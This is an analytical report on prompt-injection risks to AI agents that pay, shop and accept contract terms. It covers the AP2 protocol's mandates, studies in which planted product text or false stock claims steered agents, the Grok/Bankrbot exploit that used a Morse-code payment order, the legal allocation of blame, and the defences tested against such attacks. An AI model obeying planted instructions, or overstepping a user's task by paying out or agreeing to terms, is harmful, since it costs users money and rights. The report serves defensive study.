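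Version 0.1 of AP2 covered only purchases made with the user present and described purchases made without the user present as a plan. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added them and reorganised the mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the wallet provider and card network what the agent may pay. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits, such as a range of amounts or a list of permitted payees, while a closed one covers a single purchase.

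A user who is present signs the closed mandates directly. A user who is leaving signs open mandates that name the agent's public key, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its matching key. The merchant and the payment companies must then use ordinary code, not a language model, to check that the purchase is within the user's limits. Both closed mandates contain a digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed cart, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart.

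The agent's signature gives less assurance than the user's. If injected text persuades the agent to buy something harmful within the signed limits, the agent will sign for it and every check will pass. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible", treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the signed limits to cap the loss. Brodt and colleagues give developers similar advice.

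The protocol may change further. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing AP2 to the alliance, an industry association that sets open standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using AP2 as a starting point for new specifications, together with Verifiable Intent, a record of what users have authorised that Google developed with Mastercard. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they built their own for *Beyond the Mandate*. They listed 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one configuration.

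### Who the mandates protect in a dispute

Version 0.1 includes a guide to how card networks might assign blame, although each network sets its own rules. If the agent picks the wrong item and the user approves the cart, the user's signature is evidence against a refund. If the agent buys something that breaks the conditions in the intent mandate, the user can support their case by comparing the mandate with the cart. The guide also covers undelivered goods, stolen accounts and users who falsely deny a purchase.

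It does not cover a purchase that meets every condition but results from a misleading product description. The mandates would then help the seller who wrote the description, since they prove that the user agreed to the purchase or to limits that allowed it.

The protocol also gives sellers a legitimate reason to try to influence the agent. Version 0.1 lets merchants send offers and suggest additional or more expensive products, and the agent should pass these messages on to the user. A filter that removed all sales talk would also remove them.

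### Tests of shopping agents

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, January 2026) reported the first prompt injection tests of AP2. The researchers, from the University of Georgia and Kennesaw State University, built a test shop for purchases made with the user present. Four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, represented the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the wallet provider. Every trial used the same request, for basketball shoes to wear outdoors.

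In ten trials with honest product descriptions, the agent never put an irrelevant product first. In ten more trials, one description contained an instruction to rank that product first, and the agent did so every time. In six of those ten, the ranking clearly went against what the user wanted. In the other four, the product was a partial match, so it's harder to tell how much worse the choice was.

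Debi and colleagues measured the ranking, not completed purchases. The user still had to accept the top suggestion and approve the cart, and a careful shopper might have done neither. The study shows that a seller could influence the agent's advice, but not how many sales or how much money would follow.

In a separate set of ten trials, a dishonest user tried to get the agent to reveal another customer's data. The agent did so in two trials and made a partial attempt in three more. With only ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. This attack was also a direct injection, and a wallet provider could prevent it by refusing any request for an account other than the one logged in. The model dates from 2025, so neither result is much evidence about current models.

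A larger study from September 2026 comes closer to measuring purchases. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran Google's sample code for version 0.2 with a dishonest merchant and an honest user. They tested three attacks, all delivered through product descriptions:

| What the merchant's text did | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
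| Told the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| Claimed that the cheaper product was unavailable | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials |

Louck and colleagues measured the cart attack one step beyond ranking by inspecting the signed cart. But the models they tested are small and cheap, and they had reworded the first two attacks over three rounds to make them more effective. The rate for the cart attack was 14% in the first round.

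Like the false approval in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email, the claim about availability contains no instruction for a model to ignore. It worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23% to 73%. The larger models were no safer, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62%. The claim worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41% of trials and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2%. Claude often asked the merchant to confirm the stock or suggested another product. Models can therefore learn to resist such claims, but buyers cannot assume that a more capable model will resist them.

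Louck and colleagues also tested false claims on Google's own consumer assistant. When they pasted the text into the chat, the assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When it fetched a web page containing the same text, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. It never did so in 12 trials with a page that lacked the claim. The trials are few and measure only recommendations, but the large difference suggests that the assistant was better protected against false claims in users' messages than in web pages it fetched.

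A false claim about stock is also the hardest of the three attacks for a payment system to detect. Louck and colleagues added checks that compared each cart with the products and prices the merchant had displayed. All 68 carts resulting from false claims passed, because the agent had chosen a real product at its real price.

They also tested the limits that version 0.2 already allows, using results from 27 models. A list of permitted payees would have stopped all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A ceiling at the displayed price would have stopped all 534 inflated prices but none of the 597 unrequested extras, because the extras left the total unchanged. These limits work only if a developer fills them in, and the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves them empty. The user sees the final cart in that case, but it doesn't show the cheaper product the agent passed over.

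Other researchers have found that ordinary sales talk can be enough to change what an agent buys. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), a test of attacks that unfold over many steps, planted text on several pages praised the premium version of a shirt, and the agent bought it for $49.99 after seeing one for $13.71. Across the tests, such text led agents to choose options two to three times as expensive, although the task had not changed. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) proposes a stricter measure for attacks through fake reviews, counting an attack as successful only if the agent buys the specific product the attacker promoted. It separately records whether the agent completed its task, since an agent can do so and still buy the promoted product.

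*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) had two Claude models operate a test cryptocurrency wallet and exposed them to six kinds of injection, including a fake invoice and a request to hand over ownership. The larger model resisted five. But both models proposed a deposit to a fake service that the documentation presented as genuine, and only a fixed check outside the model stopped it. The paper tried each attack once on each model, and both models had information showing that the system was a test, which may have made them more careful.

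Some weaknesses do not depend on the model and would remain even if it resisted every injection. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, found 14 in AP2's version 0.2 code, mostly by analysing the code rather than attacking a running shop. Across the three platforms he studied, one common fault was a gap between checking a payment and recording it. Two requests that arrive together can both pass the check, so the same approval pays twice.

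### Freysa and the payment contests

Freysa, an agent in Brodt and colleagues' survey, is hard to place among these cases. In November 2024 it paid out about $47,000 despite instructions never to release the money. But its operators had set it up as a public contest in which players paid to send it messages, and whoever persuaded it to release the prize fund would win the money.

Calling this theft is misleading because the operators had invited people to persuade the agent and accepted in advance that someone might win, and nobody planted text in a page or email that the agent was reading for a user. The case is better evidence about models than about crime, since it shows that an instruction alone could not protect a fund from many motivated people when only one had to succeed.

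A later contest produced enough data to estimate how often such persuasion works. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) offered $6,500 in prizes for making a simulated bank's agent break its payment rules, then replayed the 4,371 attempts against 14 current models. In settings where the agent was allowed to pay only some recipients, the models sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 replays, or about 0.2%. Two of the 790 contest sessions behind these replays accounted for half of the failures. When ordinary code checked each recipient against a list before the payment went out, no money reached a forbidden recipient in 69,297 replays.

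Uchibeke works for the company behind the check, but code that compares a name with a list would be unlikely to let many payments to unlisted recipients through. The low rate for the models alone is more informative, but it averages over many weak attempts, and a real attacker could reuse the few that worked. The contest also provides little evidence about unintended payments, because the models on their own made a payment in 28,521 of the replays, nearly always to a permitted recipient, and Uchibeke did not assess whether those payments were legitimate.

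### Documented losses

Two cases from 2026 involved large sums of cryptocurrency. On 4 May, an attacker used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to give orders to Bankrbot, a bot that could make payments from a wallet assigned to Grok. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the attacker first sent the wallet a digital membership token that widened Grok's permissions, then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. The translation was a payment order addressed to Bankrbot, which then sent the attacker three billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000.

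CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that the attacker never obtained the wallet's private key, the secret that normally controls the funds. Grok had no obvious reason to refuse a translation, and Bankrbot received the order from the account whose wallet it managed. The payment was unauthorised, but each program did something it had been set up to do. The flaw was that Bankrbot treated whatever Grok wrote in public as an instruction from the wallet's owner.

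The membership token gave Grok new permissions, which makes this a clearer case of privilege escalation than most in Brodt and colleagues' survey. The attack also involved lateral movement, from Grok to Bankrbot.

In the other case, a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency, and the agent sent its entire holding of about 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that the incident was reported as an error. If it was, it resembles the accidental deletions. A cap on each payment would have limited the loss whatever the cause.

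Neither loss came from instructions on a web page like those Zscaler found. The two losses are also weak evidence of how often shopping agents lose money. Anyone can see transfers on a public blockchain, but a shopper who overpays for shoes may never notice, let alone report it.

### Which payments can be reversed

The same mistake can cost the user nothing or everything, depending on how the agent paid.

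| Payment method | Can anyone reverse it? | Who usually bears an unauthorised payment | Who usually bears an authorised but unwanted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Yes, the card issuer can reclaim money from the merchant | The issuer or the merchant | The buyer, unless the goods are missing or not as described |
| Bank transfer | Sometimes, if the money is still in the recipient's account | The bank, if the customer reports it in time | The payer in most countries |
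| Cryptocurrency | No, once the network has confirmed it | The wallet's owner | The wallet's owner |

Cards protect buyers better than other ways of paying. In the United States, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. It is unclear how that applies when the cardholder gave the card to a software agent and the agent went beyond its task. An issuer could argue that the agent had apparent authority.

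If the agent stayed within its task but paid for something worthless, such as the fake licence key, the buyer can dispute the charge because the product was not as described. The buyer has weaker grounds to dispute a steered purchase such as the shoes, which arrived and match their description. The practical remedy is to return them, leaving aside whether a sale obtained by a lie binds the buyer.

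An instant bank transfer can reach the recipient in seconds. The payer's bank can ask for the money back, but a thief will usually have moved it by then. Banks in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom must generally refund unauthorised transfers from consumers' accounts, but they have had less responsibility for payments that customers were tricked into making themselves. Since October 2024, however, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of such fraud, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. These rules are written for cases where the fraudster deceived the customer, and it isn't obvious that they cover a customer who knew nothing about the payment because only the agent was deceived.

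No bank or card network guarantees a cryptocurrency transfer. About 80% of the money in the Grok case was returned, according to Giskard (2026), a company that sells AI security testing, but only after holders of the currency had identified the attacker. An attacker who stayed anonymous could have kept all of it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes the funds only as "returned or converted".

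These differences matter for AP2 because the same kind of mandate can authorise any of these payments. The first version of AP2 covered only cards and other methods in which the merchant collects the money. Version 0.2 also covers payments that the user's side sends to the merchant, such as bank transfers. A mandate can help a bank or card network decide who should bear a loss, but it does not let anyone reverse a transfer that the payment system treats as final.

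## Accepting contract terms

Every purchase involves a contract, but an agent can also commit its user to one without paying anything. It might click "I agree" while opening a free account, installing a tool or connecting one service to another. If a planted instruction caused the click, accepting the terms is the last step of the attack.

### What a click can cost

| Term | What the user may lose | When the user is likely to notice |
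|---|---|---|
| Automatic renewal | Fees for another month or year | When the first charge appears, perhaps after a free trial |
| Indemnity (a promise to cover the other party's losses) | An amount that may have no upper limit | When the other party makes a claim |
| Arbitration clause | The right to take a dispute to court | When a dispute arises |
| Data permission | Control over files, messages or personal information | Possibly never |

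A payment shows up on a bank statement within days, but clicking to accept a contract usually produces a confirmation email at most, and an agent that manages the user's inbox may file that email away. The user may not learn of the contract until after the deadline for cancelling it.

The click can also affect rights the user already has. In *Wu v Uber*, New York's highest court held in November 2024 that a passenger had validly agreed to Uber's updated terms, which included an arbitration clause, when she clicked after the ride that led to her injury (Yankwitt, 2025). An agent that dismisses pop-up notices to finish a booking could accept similar terms in a second.

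Data permissions differ from the other terms because they take effect at once. When a user approves a connection between two services, one typically gives the other an access token that works until someone cancels it. An attacker who controls the connected application gains access that no longer depends on the agent and can outlast the session. This is privilege escalation in the ordinary sense. European data protection law lets people withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal doesn't retrieve data that has already been copied.

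Zscaler's test with the fake licence key comes close to showing a prompt injection that makes an agent accept contract terms. The four models that paid also accepted the site's offer, though only in a sandbox. Courts have rarely had to decide whether such an acceptance would bind a real user. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that in August 2026 a US appeals court found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents.

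### When a person clicks

People can accept terms without reading them. *Artificial acceptance*, a guide to English law by the law firm Cripps, explains that the seller only has to give the customer a fair chance to see the terms before they make the contract.

US courts also ask whether the customer had enough notice of the terms, which often depends on the page's design. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares two recent appeal decisions. In *Tejon v Zeus Networks*, a divided court held that an arbitration agreement did not bind a consumer because the link to the terms was not conspicuous enough. In *Dahdah v Rocket Mortgage*, another court required the consumer to arbitrate.

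These tests assume a human reader. A person may miss a link in small grey type, but an agent that receives the page's text will get the link too. A seller could argue that the user therefore had notice of the terms through the agent, and the user could reply that nobody had shown them the terms. If courts accepted the seller's argument, a badly designed page could bind people who use agents but not people who click for themselves.

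Even when a human agent clicks to accept terms, there can be a dispute about whom they bind. In *Consumer Advocacy Group v Walmart*, described by Best Lawyers, nobody disputed that the group's chief financial officer was acting for it when he clicked "Place Order". The California Court of Appeal still had to consider who was subject to the arbitration agreement in Walmart's terms.

### Amazon v Perplexity

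The August 2026 decision concerned Comet, the Perplexity browser that Straiker used in its Google Drive test. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted a preliminary order that Amazon had obtained to bar Comet's assistant from its shop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, under the court's reasoning, when a user gives the assistant a task on Amazon's site, the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. According to EFF, which filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

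The Ninth Circuit case was about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. It did not decide who is party to a contract, so it does not establish that a user who can access a site through an agent can also accept its terms through one. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously considered how such laws apply to AI agents. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, at an early stage of the case. Its reasoning also concerned a user who had given the assistant a task, whereas the user of a hijacked agent never asked for the action.

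### The UN Model Law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national laws on contracts made by software. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. It applies to any computer system that can act without a person's review, including systems that may respond differently to the same input. UNCITRAL (2025) published the Model Law with an official guide.

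Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in making it. A user therefore can't get out of a contract just by showing that software accepted it. The user can still object on other grounds, such as that a term is unfair under consumer law.

Article 7 determines whose action it was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the article attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected result is not enough by itself to prevent attribution. Other rules determine the legal consequences, so attributing a click to a user does not settle whether the user must pay.

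The phrase "for that purpose" is open to dispute when an agent has been hijacked. The user wanted prices compared, while the attacker wanted the contract accepted, so the attacker arguably used the system for that purpose. Under the guide, the action belongs to the person with the strongest link to it, judged objectively. The factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, and who benefited. Deployment points to the user, but an attacker may have controlled the action and benefited from it.

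The guide's comments on Article 8 support attribution to the user. Article 8 applies only to actions already attributed to a party, and the guide lists "third-party interference" among the causes the article covers. This suggests that the drafters did not expect interference alone to prevent attribution.

Article 8 then gives the user a possible way out. The other party may not rely on the action if two conditions are met:

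1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

According to the guide, a party who uses an automated system normally bears the risk of what it does, but Article 8 softens this rule. The user can invoke it to deny that a contract exists or to exclude a particular term. The article is optional. UNCITRAL put it in square brackets, with a footnote offering it to countries that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. Some drafters thought existing contract law was sufficient and feared that a special rule would interfere with it.

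The first condition may be harder to meet as prompt injection becomes better known, because a seller could argue that anyone who gives an agent broad powers should expect it to be hijacked occasionally. The better reading is probably that the test is whether the user could have expected the particular action, since the article refers to "the action" and not to the general risk. During the drafting, delegates described unexpected actions as ones where the party, had it known, would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. Most users could say this of a three-year commitment they never wanted.

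The parties can also agree to exclude Article 8, for example through a clause making customers responsible for everything their agents do. If the clause appears only in the contract that the hijacked agent accepted, relying on it would be circular, because the user denies having made that contract. A clause in an earlier agreement, such as the rules of a marketplace the user joined in person, would be harder for the user to avoid.

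### Where the Model Law applies

UNCITRAL's published lists do not identify any country that has enacted the Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL (2026) lists enactments of three model laws during 2025, all older than this one. UNCITRAL's September 2026 status table has no column for the law, so it cannot show whether any country has enacted it. UNCITRAL also asks countries to report their use of the law, so its records may lag behind enactments.

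In May 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) described the adoption of its electronic commerce texts as uneven. Its staff are preparing to combine six of them, including this one, into a single text. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another template, which the Commonwealth adopted in September 2025 to help member countries enact the newer UNCITRAL laws. This template too has no force until a country enacts it. According to the same article, Canada has adopted none of the model laws in this series since the first, from 1996.

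Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that differences between national laws hinder trade conducted by AI, and that UNCITRAL's earlier texts did not deal adequately with AI's autonomy. Until countries enact the new law, a dispute over terms that an agent accepted because of a prompt injection will probably depend on those national laws.

### The US statutes

Every US state except New York has enacted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Under the act, a program that acts without a person's review is an "electronic agent". Two electronic agents can form a contract under section 14 even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. A website's sign-up system is an electronic agent too, so the section covers an AI agent that accepts terms on a website.

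Section 14 makes such a contract possible, but it does not attribute every click to the user. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the drafters' official comment, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. The comment adds that programs might one day act autonomously, and that courts could then adapt their interpretation. The federal E-SIGN Act recognises contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

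Section 10, on errors, offers little help to the user of a hijacked agent. It lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 items instead of ten, if the system gave no chance to correct it. The individual must report the error promptly and not have benefited from the transaction.

An acceptance caused by prompt injection doesn't fit this description well, because the individual made no error while dealing with the seller's system. Even if a court counted the agent's click as the user's own error, a confirmation page would usually defeat the claim because it gives a person the chance to notice a mistake, even though a hijacked agent will probably click through it. Where its specific rules don't apply, section 10 refers to other law, including the ordinary law of mistake.

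Under that law, a person can often escape a contract made by mistake if the other party caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. The result is similar to that under Article 8, although courts may also ask whether the mistaken person took the risk of being wrong.

### Tool or bearer of authority in English law

England has no equivalent of UETA's rules on electronic agents, so lawyers reason from older principles. One view treats the agent as a tool, so whatever it sends is the user's own message. English courts generally judge such messages by how a reasonable recipient would understand them. A user's private wish not to agree makes no difference if the recipient had no reason to suspect it.

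In *Software Solutions Partners v HMRC* (2007), a tax case about insurance software, the High Court treated the software as a tool. The judge reasoned that only a person with a mind can be an agent in law. Cripps likewise concludes that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even though the technology industry uses the word.

The alternative is to treat the software as if its user had given it authority, as an employer does an employee. Chopra and White defended a version of this view in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Tech Policy Press's *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* describes a similar orthodox approach in European law, in which the AI has no legal personality but lawyers use agency rules to decide on whose authority it clicked.

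On this view, a user who permitted the agent only to compare prices has not authorised it to sign anything. The contract would still bind the user if the agent had apparent authority, which arises when the user leads the other party to believe that the agent may act. The agent's own claim to have permission isn't enough, but a seller could argue that the user created that belief by letting the agent log in to the user's account.

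The two views should usually lead to the same result when the seller knows that something is wrong, because under neither can a seller take advantage of an acceptance it knows to be unintended. The results can differ when the seller is innocent. The tool view then favours the seller, while under the authority view the user can try to show that the seller had no good reason to assume the agent could sign.

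### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered what one program's owner must know about another's mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded automatically. In April 2017, after Quoine failed to make necessary changes to its systems, the exchange lost access to outside market prices. B2C2's program fell back on a preset price of ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software then bought ether at that price on behalf of other customers. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

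The court held, four to one, that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had breached its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them. Neither program could know anything, so the majority looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer from when he wrote the software until the trades. He had not known that other traders would be mistaken and had not set the price to exploit such a mistake. Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised a fundamental error.

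The majority's approach suited programs that always produce the same output from the same input, because their programmer decided in advance how they would respond. Nobody makes that decision for each page a language model reads. For an injected acceptance, a court would probably need to consider what the people running the seller's system knew. Under Article 8, it would also consider what they should have known, which goes further than the majority did and is closer to Mance's view.

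### If the seller planted the instruction

Suppose the owner of a small design studio asks an agent to compare three invoicing programs. One seller has hidden text on its page telling agents to sign up, and the agent accepts a three-year plan.

This is the easiest case for the owner. Under Article 7, a court would probably attribute the acceptance to the owner. But the owner asked only for a comparison and could not reasonably have expected a contract. The seller knew this because it wrote the instruction, so Article 8 would stop it from relying on the acceptance. In a country without Article 8, the owner could argue that the seller caused the mistake and knew about it. This should lead to the same result in the United States or England.

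The injection is hard to prove because the seller can remove the hidden text at any time, and its own records will show an ordinary sign-up. The guide to the Model Law says that Article 8 does not decide who has to prove what, so national rules of evidence would apply. The owner's best evidence would be a log of what the agent read before it clicked, if the agent's developer keeps one.

The owner's case is weaker if the seller used a false claim instead of a hidden instruction. Suppose the seller's page falsely claimed that prices would double the next day, and the owner had allowed the agent to buy. Accepting the terms was then within the agent's task, so the owner's objection would have to rest on the false claim. Contract law offers remedies for misrepresentation, but they developed for false statements that mislead people. How they apply when only a model read the statement is less clear,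 although a court would have little reason to protect the seller.

### If a stranger planted it and the seller is innocent

Suppose instead that the text is in a review on another site. The reviewer earns a commission for each new customer and tells agents to sign up through the review's link. The seller is honest and receives what looks like a normal order.

The owner is in a much worse position. Article 7 still points to the owner as the party that accepted, and Article 8 protects them only if the seller should have known that the acceptance was unexpected. The seller could not tell this from one order, but might from hundreds of similar orders through the same link, followed by complaints. The seller's position would also be weaker if the reviewer was acting on its behalf, because a court might then treat the reviewer's knowledge as the seller's.

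In *Beckett v Bitcoin Depot*, a US case decided in February 2026 and described by Proskauer, the victim of a cryptocurrency scam had accepted a cash machine operator's terms on the machine's screen. The court held the victim to those terms despite the scam and sent the claim against the operator to arbitration.

The comparison with *Beckett* is limited because the victim there personally clicked to accept the terms, whereas the studio owner knew nothing about any contract. This difference matters most under the authority view. If nothing the owner did led the seller to believe that the agent could sign, the owner might escape the contract even though the seller was honest. Under the tool view, the owner would probably still bear the loss.

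A reasonable argument for that result is that the owner chose the agent and could have limited its permissions, while the seller could not see the review or the agent's instructions. But the owner may have had no practical way to detect the hidden text either. The Model Law leaves open any claim the owner has against the company that supplied the agent, and the owner could also sue the reviewer if they can be found. A consumer in the European Union or the UK could cancel most online contracts within 14 days, but a business generally has no such right.

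### If the user told the agent to accept any terms

In the third case, the owner tells the agent to choose one of the programs, open an account and accept whatever terms the seller offers. A planted instruction steers the agent to a program whose terms include a broad indemnity.

The owner will find it hard to call the acceptance unexpected, because they authorised a contract and gave up the chance to object to its terms, much as people do when they click without reading. Both English views lead to the same result, because the agent acted within its authority and the message looked genuine. Most of the seller's terms would bind the owner whether or not the seller was innocent. If the seller planted the instruction, though, the owner could still object to how the seller obtained the order.

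Permission to accept any terms does not extend to every contract. If the planted text also made the agent open an account with an unrelated lending company, or grant a data permission the invoicing program does not need, the owner could still say that this fell outside the task.

Courts also limit what a general acceptance covers. In *Interfoto v Stiletto*, a picture library charged an unusually high fee for returning photographs late. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the fee because the library had not done enough to draw attention to it. A US court may exclude a standard term if the seller had reason to believe the customer would have refused the contract because of it. A hidden, unlimited indemnity might fail either test, but an ordinary renewal or arbitration clause probably would not. An agent that stops and asks a person to accept the terms would avoid much of this argument.

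### When the customer manipulates the seller's system

In December 2023, Chris Bakke used direct prompt injection against Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership that had a ChatGPT-based chatbot on its website. He got the chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding, but he did not get the car.

Under the Model Law, the chatbot's promise would count as the dealership's because the dealership used the chatbot to deal with customers. But the dealership could not reasonably have expected to sell a car for a dollar, and Bakke knew that because he had caused the response, so Article 8 would prevent him from relying on the promise. The ordinary law of mistake should lead to the same result, since nobody could have taken the price for a serious offer.

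An honest customer is in a different position. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

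The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. It did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case therefore only indirectly supports the idea that an agent's acceptance binds its user. Moffatt won because he had reasonably believed what the chatbot told him, which Bakke could not have claimed about a chatbot's agreement to sell him a car for one dollar.

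## Stopping the injection before it takes hold

The advice to assume that the injection will get in, and to break the chain later, rests on the view of Brodt and colleagues that prompt injection "isn't something we can fix in current LLM technology". They don't number their premises, but the advice depends on four:

1. Nobody can reliably prevent entry.
2. Developers can constrain the later stages with rules that don't depend on the model's judgement.
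3. Breaking one stage that the attack needs prevents the harm.
4. The agent stays useful enough under these constraints to be worth having.

If premise 1 were false, developers would have little reason to accept restrictions that make their agents less useful. Premise 3 applies only to stages the attack cannot skip, and most stages in the seven-stage model are optional.

An agent that reads strangers' email lets attackers' text into its context window. If entry means only that, premise 1 is almost certainly true. Filters are meant to keep the text out, and training teaches the model to ignore any that gets through. A developer needs to know whether filters and training together make hijacking rare enough that the agent can be relied on.

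### How Brodt and colleagues rate the defences

In their paper, Brodt and colleagues review 21 classes of defence. They record the stage at which each one works and whether it prevents an attack, makes it less likely or limits the damage afterwards. They also rate what it costs in usefulness, installation and upkeep. These nine give an idea of the range:

| Stage | Defence | Effect | Loss of usefulness | Installation effort | Upkeep |
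|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Filters on incoming text | Less likely | Low | Low | High |
| Entry | Fixing the plan before the agent reads outside text | Less likely | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Entry | Separating instructions from data | Prevents | High | High | Medium |
| Privilege escalation | Training on known attacks | Less likely | Low | High | High |
| Persistence | Asking the user before saving to memory | Less likely | Medium | Medium | Low |
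| Persistence | Regular memory resets | Limits damage | High | High | Low |
| Lateral movement | Least-privilege access to tools | Less likely | Medium | High | Medium |
| Final action | Checking each action against the user's aims | Less likely | Low | Medium | Low |
| Final action | Running actions in a sandbox | Prevents | High | High | Low |

Only two of the 21 classes, sandboxing and separating instructions from data, count as outright prevention. Both have the worst rating for usefulness and for installation. Fixed policy rules can also prevent attacks if they are strict enough, but they then block more legitimate work. These ratings are a problem for premise 4 because users would notice the strongest protections most.

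The upkeep ratings support the advice to defend later stages. Developers have to update filters and attack training as new attacks appear, whereas a sandbox restricts what an action can affect, whatever text prompted it. All the ratings are the researchers' judgements, and none measures how many attacks a defence stops.

### Filters

A filter examines outside text before the model processes it and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Most filters are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a commercial example, mentioned in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

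Other detectors check how incoming text affects a model. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign that the text has diverted the model. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call, the incoming text probably caused it.

The email that led Comet to clear out a Google Drive would be hard to catch by its wording, because a filter strict enough to block it would probably also block colleagues' real notes.

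Filters can also remove material that the user needs. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Without a defence, five kinds of attack succeeded 33.3% of the time on average, and the agent finished the user's task in 44.5% of the attacked trials. A filter called PromptGuard cut the attacks' average success rate to 10.3%, but the agent finished only 25.5% of the tasks. When PromptGuard flagged part of a tool's output, the system discarded all of it.

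Brodt and colleagues' "low" rating for loss of usefulness fits some conditions better than others. PromptGuard did not lower Qwen3-4B's performance on clean tasks, but it reduced the share that a small Llama model completed from 40.2% to 32.0%.

### Training

To train a model against injections, developers usually run an automated attacker against it in a test environment and keep the injections that work. They then train the model on tasks that contain those injections. In one common method, the model earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Rewarding resistance alone would teach it to stop work whenever something looked suspicious, leaving the user's task unfinished.

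Even the combined reward doesn't fully prevent this. When He and colleagues trained the Llama model this way on one collection of attacks, its completion rate on clean tasks fell from 40.2% to 29.9%. When they trained it to imitate recorded correct behaviour instead, the rate fell to 15.5%. Their own training method avoided this loss and raised the rate slightly, to 41.2%.

### The developers' figures

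Large developers report much lower attack success rates than those measured on these small models. TechFeed gives figures from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic developed the benchmark behind them with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, to replace an older one on which Claude models had almost reached the top score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the browser result from the same card, and Digital Applied (2026) gives the coding result for two models from June. OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

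| Test | Result | What an attempt meant |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5: 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | An attack on one of 28 coding, tool-use or screen-control scenarios, using a set of 1,130 attacks |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Opus 5: 0% | An attack on an agent in one of 129 browser scenarios |
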